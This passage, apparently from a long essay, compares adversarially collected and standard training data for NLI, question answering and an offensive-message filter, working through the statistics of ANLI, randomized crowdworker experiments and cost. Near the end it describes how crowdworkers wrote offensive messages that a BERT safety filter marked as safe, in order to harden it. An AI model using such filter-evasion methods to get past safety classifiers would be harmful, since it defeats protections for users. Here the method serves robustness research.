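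### An 8,500-example sample with few adversarial examples

Bowman and colleagues tested which NLI data best prepares a model for other tasks. They trained RoBERTa on an NLI dataset, then trained separate copies of the resulting model on each of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE language benchmark. They repeated this with XLNet, another 2019 model, partly because ANLI's workers had written examples to fool RoBERTa, which might distort that model's results.

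To control for size, they drew 8,500 examples from MNLI and 8,500 from what they called the ANLI training set. They also trained on the full sets. The GLUE diagnostic score here is a correlation multiplied by 100, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies above.

| Test | MNLI, 8,500 | "ANLI", 8,500 | MNLI, full | "ANLI", full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 87.5 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
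| GLUE diagnostic | 44.6 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 49.7 |
| SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | 71.0 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| SuperGLUE, XLNet | 67.6 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 68.1 |

At equal size, the "ANLI" sample gave lower scores than MNLI on all four measures. This somewhat surprised Bowman and colleagues, who concluded that the newer data was worse once they controlled for quantity.

But their "ANLI" training set was the combination of SNLI, MNLI and the new adversarial examples, 1.1 million in all, and they drew the sample from that combination. SNLI has 549,362 training examples and MNLI has 392,702, according to the counts that Liu, Zheng and colleagues give. With ANLI's 162,865, the total is 1,104,929, and the adversarial share is 162,865 / 1,104,929 = 14.7%. A random sample of 8,500 would contain:

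| Source | Share | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 49.7% | 4,226 |
| MNLI | 35.5% | 3,021 |
| ANLI | 14.7% | 1,253 |

Only about 1,250 of the 8,500 training examples were adversarial. If 6% of those were confirmed model errors, as in ANLI's full training set, the sample contained about 75 of them. The model trained on this sample scored 35.7% on ANLI's own validation set, barely above random guessing.

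Half of the sample came from SNLI, whose hypotheses are about photo captions, and this may account for most of the deficit. On the MNLI test, a model trained on about 3,000 MNLI examples was compared with one trained on 8,500. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained the base version of RoBERTa on each full dataset separately, and its scores on the diagnostic set were 42.1 with MNLI, 36.0 with SNLI and 33.8 with ANLI. If scores simply mixed in proportion to the data, the combined sample would fall short of MNLI by 0.497 × 6.1 = 3.0 points because of SNLI and by 0.147 × 8.3 = 1.2 points because of ANLI. The total, 4.2, is close to the 4.8 that Bowman and colleagues observed. This estimate is rough, because scores need not mix this way and these come from a smaller model and much larger training sets, but it shows that SNLI could have caused most of the loss.

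The differences on SuperGLUE are too small to need much explanation. With RoBERTa, the gap is 0.5 points, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.6 and 0.3. With XLNet, the MNLI sample led by five points on COPA, which has only 100 validation questions, and the two samples were level on the other seven tasks combined.

The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. Nie and colleagues found that adding a large block of adversarial data greatly improves performance on adversarial tests without reducing it on SNLI and MNLI. Bowman and colleagues found that training on a small sample from a mixed pool, half of it SNLI, works slightly worse than training on MNLI alone. They did not test 8,500 purely adversarial examples, so their result gives no reliable estimate of how such a set would perform. With the full-size sets, the ranking reverses on three of the four measures, but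 the combined set is nearly three times as large as MNLI, so these results do not favor adversarial data either.

### Other changes to the way workers write

The main purpose of Bowman and colleagues was to test four changes to the MNLI procedure, none of which involved fooling a model. They hired 19 professional annotators and collected 8,500 examples with the plain procedure and 8,500 with each variant:

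- Annotators read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- They edited a copy of the premise instead of starting from an empty box.
- They edited a different sentence that resembled the premise.
- They wrote a hypothesis that was true (or false) of the premise but not of a second, similar sentence.

All four variants weakened the annotation artifacts, but this evidently did not make the data more useful for other tasks. On SuperGLUE, RoBERTa scored 72.2 with data from the plain procedure and between 69.2 and 70.3 with the variants. XLNet scored 67.7 with the plain data and between 66.3 and 67.3 with the variants. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every procedure, so pre-filling the boxes did not save time.

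Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, held the cost fixed instead of the number of examples. They paid workers about $15 an hour and spent $1,791 on each dataset of news text and $1,445 on each dataset of Wikipedia text. Each budget covered writing about 3,000 hypotheses or labeling about twice as many ready-made sentence pairs. Software produced the pairs by searching for similar sentences or by machine-translating a foreign sentence that matched an English one.

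The written examples gave better results than the ready-made pairs in most comparisons. When used to prepare RoBERTa for five SuperGLUE tasks, the written news examples raised its average score by 0.3 points compared with no preparation, the written Wikipedia examples lowered it by 0.5, and the ready-made pairs lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3. With BERT, all five datasets raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points. On nine NLI test sets, RoBERTa averaged 56.6% with the written news examples, 53.6% with the written Wikipedia examples, and 48.7 to 53.8% with the ready-made pairs.

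This budget would have suited a test of adversarial collection, but Vania and colleagues did not run one. Their results and those of Bowman and colleagues show that the plain procedure is hard to beat, so it would not be unusual for an adversarial dataset to only match it.

### What differs between ANLI and MNLI besides the model

Even the size-matched replacement tests do not isolate the effect of the model in the loop, because ANLI differs from the standard datasets in several other ways. Its passages are several sentences long, whereas SNLI's premises are short captions. It has only 10,776 passages, with about 16 hypotheses for each, while MNLI's workers wrote three per premise. Its labels are uneven, with 42% neutral and 26% contradiction. Different workers also wrote its hypotheses, and they received feedback and a bonus.

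Differences in annotators and source text can affect results even when no model is involved in data collection. Bowman and colleagues' plain procedure closely followed MNLI's, but used other annotators and Wikipedia text. RoBERTa trained on their data scored 6.0 points lower on MNLI and 1.2 points higher on SuperGLUE than RoBERTa trained on an equal sample of MNLI. Both differences are larger than those between the MNLI sample and the supposed ANLI sample, which were 1.9 and 0.5 points. Giving annotators paragraphs instead of sentences lowered the diagnostic score from 40.5 to 31.7, although the training setup cut off long inputs, which may have exaggerated the loss. A dataset with ANLI's passages and workers might therefore have differed from MNLI by several points even if the workers had not tried to fool a model.

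None of the studies described here collected standard hypotheses for ANLI's passages, which would have removed at least some of these differences.

Selecting examples by a model's errors is one part of the adversarial method, and it is easier to isolate because no new examples have to be written. Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, then replaced up to 500 examples per label with other SNLI examples that the model had misclassified, so the source text and writing procedure stayed the same. Average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.4% on difficult test sets, including ANLI, and from 79.6% to 78.6% on easier ones. Replacing the same number at random gave 59.5% on the difficult sets and 79.2% on the easier ones.

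The likely reason is bad labels. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the misclassified examples and disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI examples. Choosing the examples the model was least certain about introduced fewer label errors (24%) and raised accuracy to 61.1% on the difficult sets and 80.3% on the easier ones.

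## A randomized experiment in question answering

In *Beat the AI*, the adversarial and standard questions came from different people working years apart on different platforms. Kaushik and colleagues removed that weakness by randomly assigning 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a pretrained language model from 2020), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages and wrote five questions per passage.

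Before collection began, the researchers trained both models in the loop on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions. The passages for the experiment also came from Natural Questions.

The project cost about $50,000. If each group covered all 10,000 passages, base pay of $0.75 per passage came to $22,500, and bonuses of $0.15 for each question that fooled the model came to at most $15,000. The average writer would then have written about 200 questions on about 40 passages.

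### Matching the questions passage by passage

The researchers compared three training sets of equal size: a fooled subset, a random subset and a standard set. They matched the three sets on every passage. An invented passage shows how this works:

The lighthouse at Carrow opened in 1871. A storm damaged it in 1903, and the harbor board reopened it in 1906 under a new keeper, Ann Hale.

Suppose a writer in the BERT group produces these five questions:

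| Question | Correct answer | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the lighthouse open? | 1871 | 1871 |
| Who was the new keeper? | Ann Hale | Ann Hale |
| What damaged the lighthouse? | a storm | a storm |
| From what year could ships rely on the light again? | 1906 | 1871 |
| Which is the second of the three dates? | 1903 | 1871 |

The last two fooled BERT, so they go into the fooled subset. The random subset gets two of the same five questions, drawn at random, and the standard set gets two of the five that someone wrote about this passage without a model. If none of the five questions written against BERT fooled it, the passage is left out of all three sets. The questions written against ELECTRA were matched the same way.

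This procedure keeps the passages and the number of questions equal across the subsets, but it also affects what the random subset contains. In the lighthouse example, each question has a 2/5 chance of selection, so the random subset contains an average of 0.8 fooling questions out of two. More generally, a passage with *k* fooling questions contributes *k* questions to the random subset, of which *k*²/5 fooled the model on average, so passages where the model failed often carry more weight.

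If three passages with five questions each have zero, one and four fooling questions, the fooling rate is 5 out of 15, or 33%. The first passage drops out, and the other two contribute five questions to the random subset, of which 1/5 + 16/5 = 3.4 fooled the model on average. That is 68%, about twice the fooling rate. The random subset therefore resembles the fooled subset more than a random draw from everything the group wrote would, so any difference between models trained on the two subsets probably understates the effect of discarding failed attempts.

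The same selection affects the standard set. If every question had an independent 20% chance of fooling the model, all five attempts would fail on 33% of passages (0.8⁵), and those passages would drop out along with their standard questions. Someone who collected standard data alone would keep them. The experiment therefore compares ways of writing questions only on passages where people can fool the model.

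### The test sets

Kaushik and colleagues tested the trained models on the three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI* and on twelve datasets from the MRQA shared task. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) had converted the twelve datasets to a single format in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, where every answer is a span of the passage. The counts below are for MRQA's development portions.

| Dataset | Source of questions | Source of passages | Did the question writer see the passage? | Questions |
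|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes | 10,507 |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Yes | 5,904 |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes | 1,503 |
| RACE | Exam writers | School English exams in China | Yes | 674 |
| TextbookQA | Domain experts | Science textbooks | Yes | 1,503 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | Wikipedia | No | 12,836 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | No, only a headline and summary | 4,212 |
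| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Bing search results | No | 7,785 |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Google search snippets | No | 16,980 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Abstracts of scientific articles | No | 1,504 |
| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Movie plots | No, only another plot summary | 1,501 |
| RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | No | 2,948 |

The twelve datasets are a much broader test than Natural Questions, the only ordinary dataset that *Beat the AI* relied on. Seven of them contain questions whose writers had not seen the passage. The writers of both the adversarial and the standard training questions had seen it, so neither kind of training data has an obvious advantage on those seven.

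One of the twelve, DROP, is itself an adversarial test set.

### Results

On the three adversarial test sets, models trained on adversarial data usually did better than models trained on standard data. This agrees with *Beat the AI*, but the evidence here is stronger in one respect, because the new training questions came from different workers and passages than the test questions, and the models in the loop had trained on Natural Questions instead of SQuAD. Skills learned from one adversarial dataset evidently carry over to another.

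On most of the MRQA datasets, adversarial data did worse. The table gives the average difference in exact match across all twelve.

| Model trained | Adversarial training set | Difference from standard data (EM points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled subset | about −10 |
| BERT | Random subset | about −3 |
| RoBERTa | Random subset | about −1 |

For BERT, the loss relative to standard training data shrinks from 10 points to about 3 when the adversarial training set also includes questions that failed to fool the model. Across models and test sets, the random subset generally trained better models than the fooled subset, probably because the fooled subset lacks the easier questions that ordinary tests contain.

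Questions that failed to fool the model were still worth keeping for training a model to answer ordinary questions, and they cost less because they earned no bonus. Researchers who collect data adversarially often treat these questions as waste and value only the ones that fooled the model.

In ANLI, by contrast, confirmed model errors made better training data than unverified examples. But the test sets also consisted of confirmed errors, which favors training on such errors, and the unverified examples may have contained more wrong labels. The two results might differ partly because selecting for errors helps on tests built from errors and hurts elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random subset usually did at least as well on the *Beat the AI* tests, which were also built from model errors.

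RoBERTa's average loss of about 1 point with the random subset looks negligible, but it combines large differences in both directions:

| Result with the random subset, compared with standard data | Test sets |
|---|---|
| Improved | DROP (+14 EM points), and usually the three *Beat the AI* sets |
| About the same | Natural Questions |
| Worse | SearchQA (−8 EM points), and a smaller loss on average across the remaining datasets |

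The two large differences are probably not due to chance in which questions the tests contain. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 1.3 points on 1,503 DROP questions and 0.4 points on 16,980 SearchQA questions.

DROP raises RoBERTa's average substantially. An average of −1 over twelve datasets is a total of −12. Without DROP's +14, the other eleven total −26, an average of about −2.4. Because the −1 is rounded, the true average for the eleven is between about −2 and −3. So on the datasets that were not collected adversarially, RoBERTa lost roughly as much from adversarial training data as BERT's overall average suggests BERT did.

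The gain on DROP also applies to only part of that dataset. Two thirds of the answers in the full training set are numbers, many of which a reader must calculate, but MRQA keeps only the questions whose answer is a span of the passage. "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" qualifies, because the kicker's name is in the passage, but a question about how many more dollars a painting fetched than expected does not. Dua and colleagues also showed their writers examples of questions that involve counting, comparing and arithmetic. Adversarial training questions may help on DROP because they require more work with numbers, but instructions alone might also have produced such questions.

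The SearchQA result is harder to interpret. The dataset's questions are quiz clues, and its passages are strings of search snippets, averaging 749 tokens (words or pieces of words) after MRQA cut them to a maximum of 800. Neither kind of training data is much like this. The 8-point loss shows that adversarial questions can prepare a model less well than standard ones for an unfamiliar format, but we can't tell from it which property of the questions is responsible.

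Another reason for some caution about the smaller average differences is that exact match depends on where an answer begins and ends. Differences in how the two groups of writers marked their answers could partly explain a gap of 1 to 3 points, but could not plausibly account for a gap of 10.

### Adding the original 23,100 examples

Kaushik and colleagues also added each new training set to the 23,100 Natural Questions examples used to train the models in the loop. They added equal numbers of adversarial and new standard questions to separate copies of this data, which provided the control that *Beat the AI* lacked when it added adversarial questions to SQuAD.

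The differences became smaller. Adversarial data now matched standard data on more of the test sets, but it was still not better for ordinary questions in general. Some narrowing is expected because the competing training sets share 23,100 examples. These original examples also supply the ordinary questions missing from a subset of questions that fooled the model, as SQuAD's questions did in *Beat the AI*.

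Adding adversarial questions to an existing standard dataset is therefore less risky than training on adversarial questions alone. But the randomized comparison gives little reason to expect them to help more on ordinary tests than the same number of new standard questions would. It also casts doubt on how much of the MRQA improvement reported in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* came from the adversarial method.

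### How certain the differences are

The researchers trained each model several times with different random seeds and reported the standard deviation of the scores. Seeds determine details such as the order of the training examples. The deviations therefore measure how much the score would change if someone trained again on the same questions, but not how much it would change if the researchers hired new writers and collected new questions.

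The second kind of variation can be larger. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, two of which used BERT, and trained 200 models for each source. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and varying the model's initial weights generally caused less than half as much. If it were exactly half, a standard deviation of 1.0 points between initializations would correspond to 1.4 points between samples of data.

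That figure does not apply directly to the question answering experiment. Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the training and test examples together, and found that most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. Several MRQA datasets are large enough to make this source of variation small. Their method also treats every example as an independent draw, whereas each writer in the randomized experiment contributed many questions.

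A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether the same people wrote its training and test examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant trained BERT on three crowdsourced datasets and tested it on examples from people who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy on questions from groups of five new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and far more examples, accuracy on new writers' examples ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

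Geva and colleagues tested whether the unseen writers had simply written harder questions by moving some of a writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and a third dataset, CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the writer had been lowering accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

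With 741 writers in three groups of about 247, the randomized experiment is probably closer to MNLI than to OpenBookQA. Its test sets also come from other projects, so models from every condition are tested on questions from writers whose work they weren't trained on. But the experiment randomly assigned writers, not individual questions, so the evidence for a difference between conditions depends on a few hundred people in each, even though they wrote thousands of questions.

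A fooled subset may depend on even fewer people. If two writers each produce 100 questions, and one fools the model 60% of the time and the other 10%, the first accounts for 60 of the 70 fooling questions, or 86%, though the two would contribute equally to a standard set. A new group of adversarial writers with a different top performer might produce a noticeably different fooled subset, and repeating the training runs would not reveal this.

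BERT's 10-point loss is also uncertain because its scores after training on the fooled subset varied widely between runs. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that the large version of BERT, when trained on a small dataset, can give very different results with different random seeds and sometimes fails to learn the task. A single failure can distort an average. If four runs score 30 and a fifth scores 5, the mean is 25. Better training settings eliminated such failures in that study. Some of the loss with the fooled subset may therefore come from unstable training, and the 7-point advantage of the random subset is better evidence that it was superior than of how large the difference is.

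The overall finding is still well supported. The experiment assigned writers at random, gave both groups the same passages, and found that adversarial data had a disadvantage on ordinary tests with more than one model and on many unrelated datasets. The size of that disadvantage is much less certain, especially for RoBERTa.

### Cost and the single round

The experiment compared equal numbers of questions, but adversarial questions cost more to collect. If one attempt in five fools the model, 1,000 fooling questions cost as much as 6,000 standard ones. Even with equal numbers, models trained on adversarial data did worse on most ordinary tests. They usually did better on adversarial tests, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on several times as many standard questions would have closed that gap.

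The experiment could have separated the effect of the bonus from the effect of seeing the model's answers by adding a fourth group of writers, who would earn a bonus for each question a model got wrong but would not see its answers.

The writers faced the same two models throughout a single round of collection, so they had no need to move on from a type of question that kept fooling the models. Wallace and colleagues suspected that this was why the data helped only on adversarial tests, and that collecting it over many rounds, with the model retrained after each one, would also help on ordinary questions.

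## Twenty rounds of NLI collection under three conditions

Wallace and colleagues collected NLI hypotheses over twenty rounds to test whether more rounds would make adversarial data more useful. By the end, models trained on adversarial data did better on a test that used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, but there was almost no difference on tests with other premises.

### Ten paragraphs and three groups of writers

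Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in parallel. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a static model, and one tried to fool a dynamic model. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 over the twenty rounds. All three used the same ten paragraphs as premises.

The starting model was RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI, according to study co-author Kiela's talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (2022). The researchers retrained the dynamic group's model after every round, so a trick that worked in round 3 might not work in round 4. Training on all earlier rounds also guards against a problem Kiela and colleagues had raised, in which workers concentrate on a model's newest weakness and the retrained model forgets what it learned before.

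The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that they could afford many rounds, have some hope of reaching the point where more data stops helping, and write a test that covered the paragraphs broadly. They chose paragraphs that included a wide range of linguistic phenomena.

The resulting dataset is unusually dense. Each group wrote 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph, compared with about 16 per passage in ANLI and three per premise in MNLI. By the later rounds, workers without a model who write the first thing that comes to mind will mostly repeat what others have already written. In an ordinary project, they would have moved on to a new premise long before then.

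The researchers kept the three groups of workers separate but do not report assigning workers at random, so the comparison is weaker than the one in the question answering experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. Workers who enjoy trying to beat a model may have chosen the adversarial tasks or stayed with them longer.

### What survived verification

Verification covered all three conditions, and the researchers trained only on hypotheses whose labels it confirmed. This avoids a weakness of ANLI, where most of the training examples were unverified. It also left the three groups with different amounts of data:

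| Condition | Hypotheses written | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 69.9% |
| Static model | 11,000 | 7,102 | 64.6% |
| Dynamic model | 11,000 | 6,911 | 62.8% |

Even without a model, three in ten hypotheses failed the agreement check. Some had wrong labels, but others were probably just hard or ambiguous, since the check can't easily distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that many readers would miss. More failed in the adversarial groups, as one would expect from workers looking for difficult cases.

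Most of the surviving hypotheses in the dynamic set were probably ones that the model got right. Confirmed model errors made up 9.5% of the examples in ANLI, and a rate above 60% here is hard to believe. The dynamic set is therefore almost certainly not a fooled subset. It is closer to a random subset, the kind that generally worked better in the randomized question answering experiment.

The dynamic group ended up with 10% fewer training examples than the group with no model. Any advantage of the dynamic data at the end of the experiment therefore holds per training example as well as per hypothesis written.

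### Results on the expert-written test

The main test was the expert-written set of 979 examples, all of them about the same ten paragraphs. Human accuracy on it was 93.2%.

For the first four rounds, the data collected without a model gave the best results. The dynamic data then overtook it, and after twenty rounds the model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4%. Wallace and colleagues report that it made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data collected without a model.

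A relative reduction in errors can sound larger than the same result in accuracy points. The dynamic model scored 84.4%, so its error rate was 15.6%. If that is 26% lower than the error rate of the model trained on standard data, the standard model's error rate was 15.6 / 0.74 = 21.1% and its accuracy was about 78.9%. The difference is about 5.5 points, or 54 of the 979 test examples, and closes a little under 40% of the gap between the standard model and human accuracy.

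A difference this large is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of test examples. Its standard error would be about 1.7 points if the two scores were independent, and should be smaller because both models were tested on the same examples. But the 979 examples concern only ten paragraphs, and each condition produced one dataset from one group of writers. Repeating the experiment with ten other paragraphs and new writers could give a noticeably different gap.

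The lead changed after round four, which affects how to interpret the earlier studies. If this experiment had stopped after three rounds, as ANLI did, it would have favored standard data. This is probably because standard data covers the common inferences first. In the early rounds, a model still has much to learn from ordinary hypotheses about each paragraph, and workers trying to fool a model write fewer of them. Later, the ordinary hypotheses become repetitive, while workers facing a retrained model still have a reason to look for something new. Consistent with this, the dynamic hypotheses were more varied and complex, with fewer annotation artifacts. One mathematical model of repeated collection suggests that progress can stall after three rounds, but here the dynamic data gained on the standard data well after that.

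### A smaller gain with another model

Because workers had written the adversarial hypotheses against RoBERTa, some of the gain might be specific to RoBERTa. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a 2019 language model from Google, on the final datasets.

| Model trained | No-model data | Dynamic data | Difference (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | about 78.9 | 84.4 | about 5.5 | 26% |
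| ALBERT | 83.1 | 85.8 | 2.7 | 16% |

When ALBERT replaced RoBERTa, the order of the conditions stayed the same, but the gap between dynamic data and data collected without a model halved. ALBERT trained on data collected without a model came within 1.3 points of RoBERTa trained on dynamic data, so changing the model improved the score about three quarters as much as changing the collection method. With dynamic data, changing the model added only 1.4 points. These results are consistent with adversarial workers having partly corrected weaknesses that RoBERTa has and ALBERT mostly lacks, but two models are too few to establish this.

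ALBERT scored 84.6% with the static data, 1.5 points above its score with the no-model data and 1.2 below its score with the dynamic data. More than half of the gain from no-model to dynamic data therefore came without retraining the model in the loop. Neither difference is reliable by itself, because 1.2 points is about 12 test examples and a single score near 85% has a standard error of 1.1 points.

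### No difference on other premises

Wallace and colleagues also tested the RoBERTa models on two existing datasets with other premises, HANS and mismatched MNLI, whose genres do not appear in MNLI's training data. HANS tests for misleading word overlap, as in "The senator thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the senator". On both datasets, the models from all three conditions and the starting model scored about the same.

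The gain on the expert-written test is therefore a gain on new hypotheses about premises the model saw in training, which is easier to achieve than a gain on new premises. Suppose the training data pairs the invented passage about the lighthouse at Carrow, damaged in 1903 and reopened in 1906, with the hypothesis "The light was out of service for about three years", labeled as entailment. An expert then writes "Ships could not rely on the light in 1905" for the test. A model may do better on this new hypothesis because it has become better at reasoning about periods of time, which would also help with a passage about a bridge that closed in 1954 and reopened in 1958. Or it may have learned something about this one lighthouse, which would not help with the bridge passage.

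With roughly 700 verified hypotheses per paragraph, a model can learn a lot about the specific paragraphs. Workers trying to fool a model probably also write about more of the less obvious facts in a paragraph, and experts writing a broad test will ask about some of the same facts. Knowing these facts and being better at inference in general would both raise a model's score on the expert-written test, so the score can't separate the two.

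HANS and mismatched MNLI could have shown a more general improvement, but both are limited as tests. The starting model had already trained on MNLI, and scores on the mismatched set have little room to improve. The stronger model in *DeBERTa* (2020) reached 91.1%, only half a point above RoBERTa's score with standard data alone. HANS scores have more room to improve, since replacing part of MNLI with WANLI raised RoBERTa-large's score by 5 points. But HANS tests only one narrow weakness, and its short, artificial sentences are very different from the ten paragraphs.

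The verified dynamic examples were also few, equal to only 0.7% of the number of training examples in SNLI and MNLI. More hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs might not have changed performance much on other premises, even if workers had written them extremely well.

The standard data did not raise scores on these tests either, so the experiment gives almost no information about which method is better for unfamiliar premises. Twenty rounds of adversarial data did no visible harm there, unlike the single round in the question answering experiment, but all the models here were also trained on a large standard dataset.

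Researchers could run a better test with the same data by training on nine of the paragraphs, testing on the expert-written examples for the tenth, and repeating this for each paragraph. If most of the 5.5-point gain remained, workers would have taught the model something general about inference, whereas a gain that disappeared would have come mainly from familiarity with the paragraphs.

Kiela was more optimistic in his talk, describing the results as a virtuous cycle and asking why anyone would still collect data the traditional way if adversarial collection gives better training and test data faster. The experiment supports that view for someone who needs a model to handle a fixed set of documents, such as the terms of ten insurance policies. It offers much less support for a general NLI dataset, because most of the premises that a user supplies will be new.

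### Comparing the methods at equal cost

The three groups wrote equal numbers of hypotheses, but each adversarial one cost about twice as much. The older datasets show a similar ratio. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and validating an ANLI example cost about $1.00, which is 1.6 times the $0.64 for a validated MNLI example and twice the $0.50 for SNLI. They also expect the cost to rise over successive rounds as models become harder to fool, so an average over twenty rounds may understate the cost of the last few.

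If the factor of two is per hypothesis written, it rises to about 2.2 per usable example (2 × 7,684 / 6,911), because fewer adversarial hypotheses passed verification.

For small budgets, the results favor standard collection, although Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial data is still the better value. The money for eight rounds of standard collection buys only four dynamic rounds. Standard data was ahead when both methods had four rounds, so it should be further ahead with eight, unless additional standard data lowers accuracy. On this test, standard collection is therefore the better choice for budgets up to at least the cost of 4,400 standard hypotheses.

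A larger budget covers either twenty standard rounds or ten dynamic rounds, and the dynamic data is the better value at that budget if it had already passed 78.9% by round 10. Doubling that budget covers twenty dynamic rounds or forty standard rounds, but nobody collected forty standard rounds. The dynamic data is the better value at the doubled budget if another 11,000 standard hypotheses would have added less than 5.5 points.

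A rough calculation can fill in the missing figures. Suppose the two methods had equal accuracy after four rounds, and each later doubling of the data added a fixed number of points that differed by method. Going from four rounds to twenty is log₂(20/4) = 2.32 doublings. The chart of accuracy by round runs from about 70% to 90%, so 70% is a reasonable lower limit for the shared score after four rounds. Starting from 70%, standard data gained (78.9 − 70) / 2.32 = 3.8 points per doubling and dynamic data gained 6.2. The table gives the results for starting scores of 70% and 75%.

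| Assumed accuracy after four rounds | Standard, 20 rounds | Dynamic, 10 rounds (same cost) | Standard, 40 rounds | Dynamic, 20 rounds (same cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.9 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| 75% | 78.9 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

At the smaller of these two budgets, either method could lead. At the larger one, dynamic data leads under both assumptions. Standard data would need to gain 5.5 points per doubling to catch up, which would put both methods at only about 66% after round four. Using the cost ratio of 2.2 instead of 2 raises the standard score in the first row to 83.3%, still below 84.4%. If the standard curve had flattened by round twenty, as one would expect from the repetitive hypotheses, dynamic data would lead by more.

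So the claim is plausible for RoBERTa, at a large budget, on these ten paragraphs. It's much less certain for ALBERT. ALBERT's final gap was 2.7 points, so standard data would be better at equal cost if doubling it added more than that. RoBERTa's calculated gain is between 1.7 and 3.8 points per doubling, and ALBERT's could be above or below 2.7.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer would spend the extra money on the same ten paragraphs, bringing the total to 2,200 hypotheses on each. Few buyers would do that, since the money saved by not using a model in the loop could pay workers to write about hundreds of new premises, where ordinary hypotheses would not yet be repetitive. Such data would probably help less on this test and more on tests like mismatched MNLI. The experiment has no condition that tests this option, so its comparison of value applies only to projects that must use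 a fixed set of texts.

### Replacing the human writers

Much of the cost comes from paying people to write and check hypotheses, and recent work has automated both steps. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, used language models to run a similar loop:

1. For each premise and target label, software retrieves similar labeled examples, and a language model uses them as a guide for writing new hypotheses.
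2. The model being trained tries to label each hypothesis, and the system keeps only the ones it gets wrong.
3. Three other models judge the label, and a hypothesis survives only if all three agree with it.
4. Software groups the surviving errors by similarity, so that one group might involve negation and another numbers.
5. A small neural network chooses which groups to train on, within a fixed budget. It learns from the results of earlier rounds, with a reward for better validation scores and penalties for forgetting the original data and for using more examples.
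6. The model trains on a mixture of the original data and the selected errors, and the loop starts again.

The last two steps address problems that affected the human experiments. Human workers choose the kinds of error that are easiest to find, whereas this system favors the kinds that have improved the model. Mixing in original examples keeps the training data from containing only difficult cases. RoBERTa-base improved from 88.5 to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0 to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7 to 72.0% on MNLI. Kazoom and colleagues report better results than with machine-written data that did not target the model's errors.

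The study collected no human-written data, adversarial or standard, so its results do not show how the two compare. Because the vote must be unanimous, the system can use only hypotheses that all three judges label correctly and the trained model mislabels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from transferring knowledge from stronger models to a small one from 2019, which would be harder with a model that is already as good as the judges.

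## Comparisons in other tasks, with assisted workers and with newer models

### Detecting offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) collected both standard and adversarial training data for a filter that detects offensive messages. Adversarial tests are closer to real use for this task than for question answering, because people who send offensive messages often want to get past the filter, while people who use a question answering system rarely want it to fail.

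The researchers started with a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers in the adversarial condition wrote messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, but that the model would mark as safe. After 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the model and began another round, for three rounds in all. From the second round on, a message counted as successful only if both the original model and the latest one marked it as safe. In the standard condition, workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no model present and otherwise the same instructions.

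For every offensive message, the researchers added nine safe ones from a dataset of small talk. They set aside a fifth of the data for validation and testing, which left 800 offensive training messages per round in each condition. Every model also trained on the Wikipedia comments.

The standard and adversarial sets are well matched, but not perfectly. Dinan and colleagues do not report assigning workers at random, and they mention topic suggestions (bowling, Gouda cheese) only for the adversarial writers. The adversarial set also contains only examples that fooled the model.

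F1 means something different here than in question answering. It combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the model flags.

| Offensive messages added to the Wikipedia data | Wikipedia test | Standard test | Adversarial round 1 | Adversarial round 2 | Adversarial round 3 | Adversarial, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
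| None | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0* | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| 800 standard | 80.6 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| 1,600 standard | 81.1 | 85.8 | 69.3 | 26.4 | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| 2,400 standard | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
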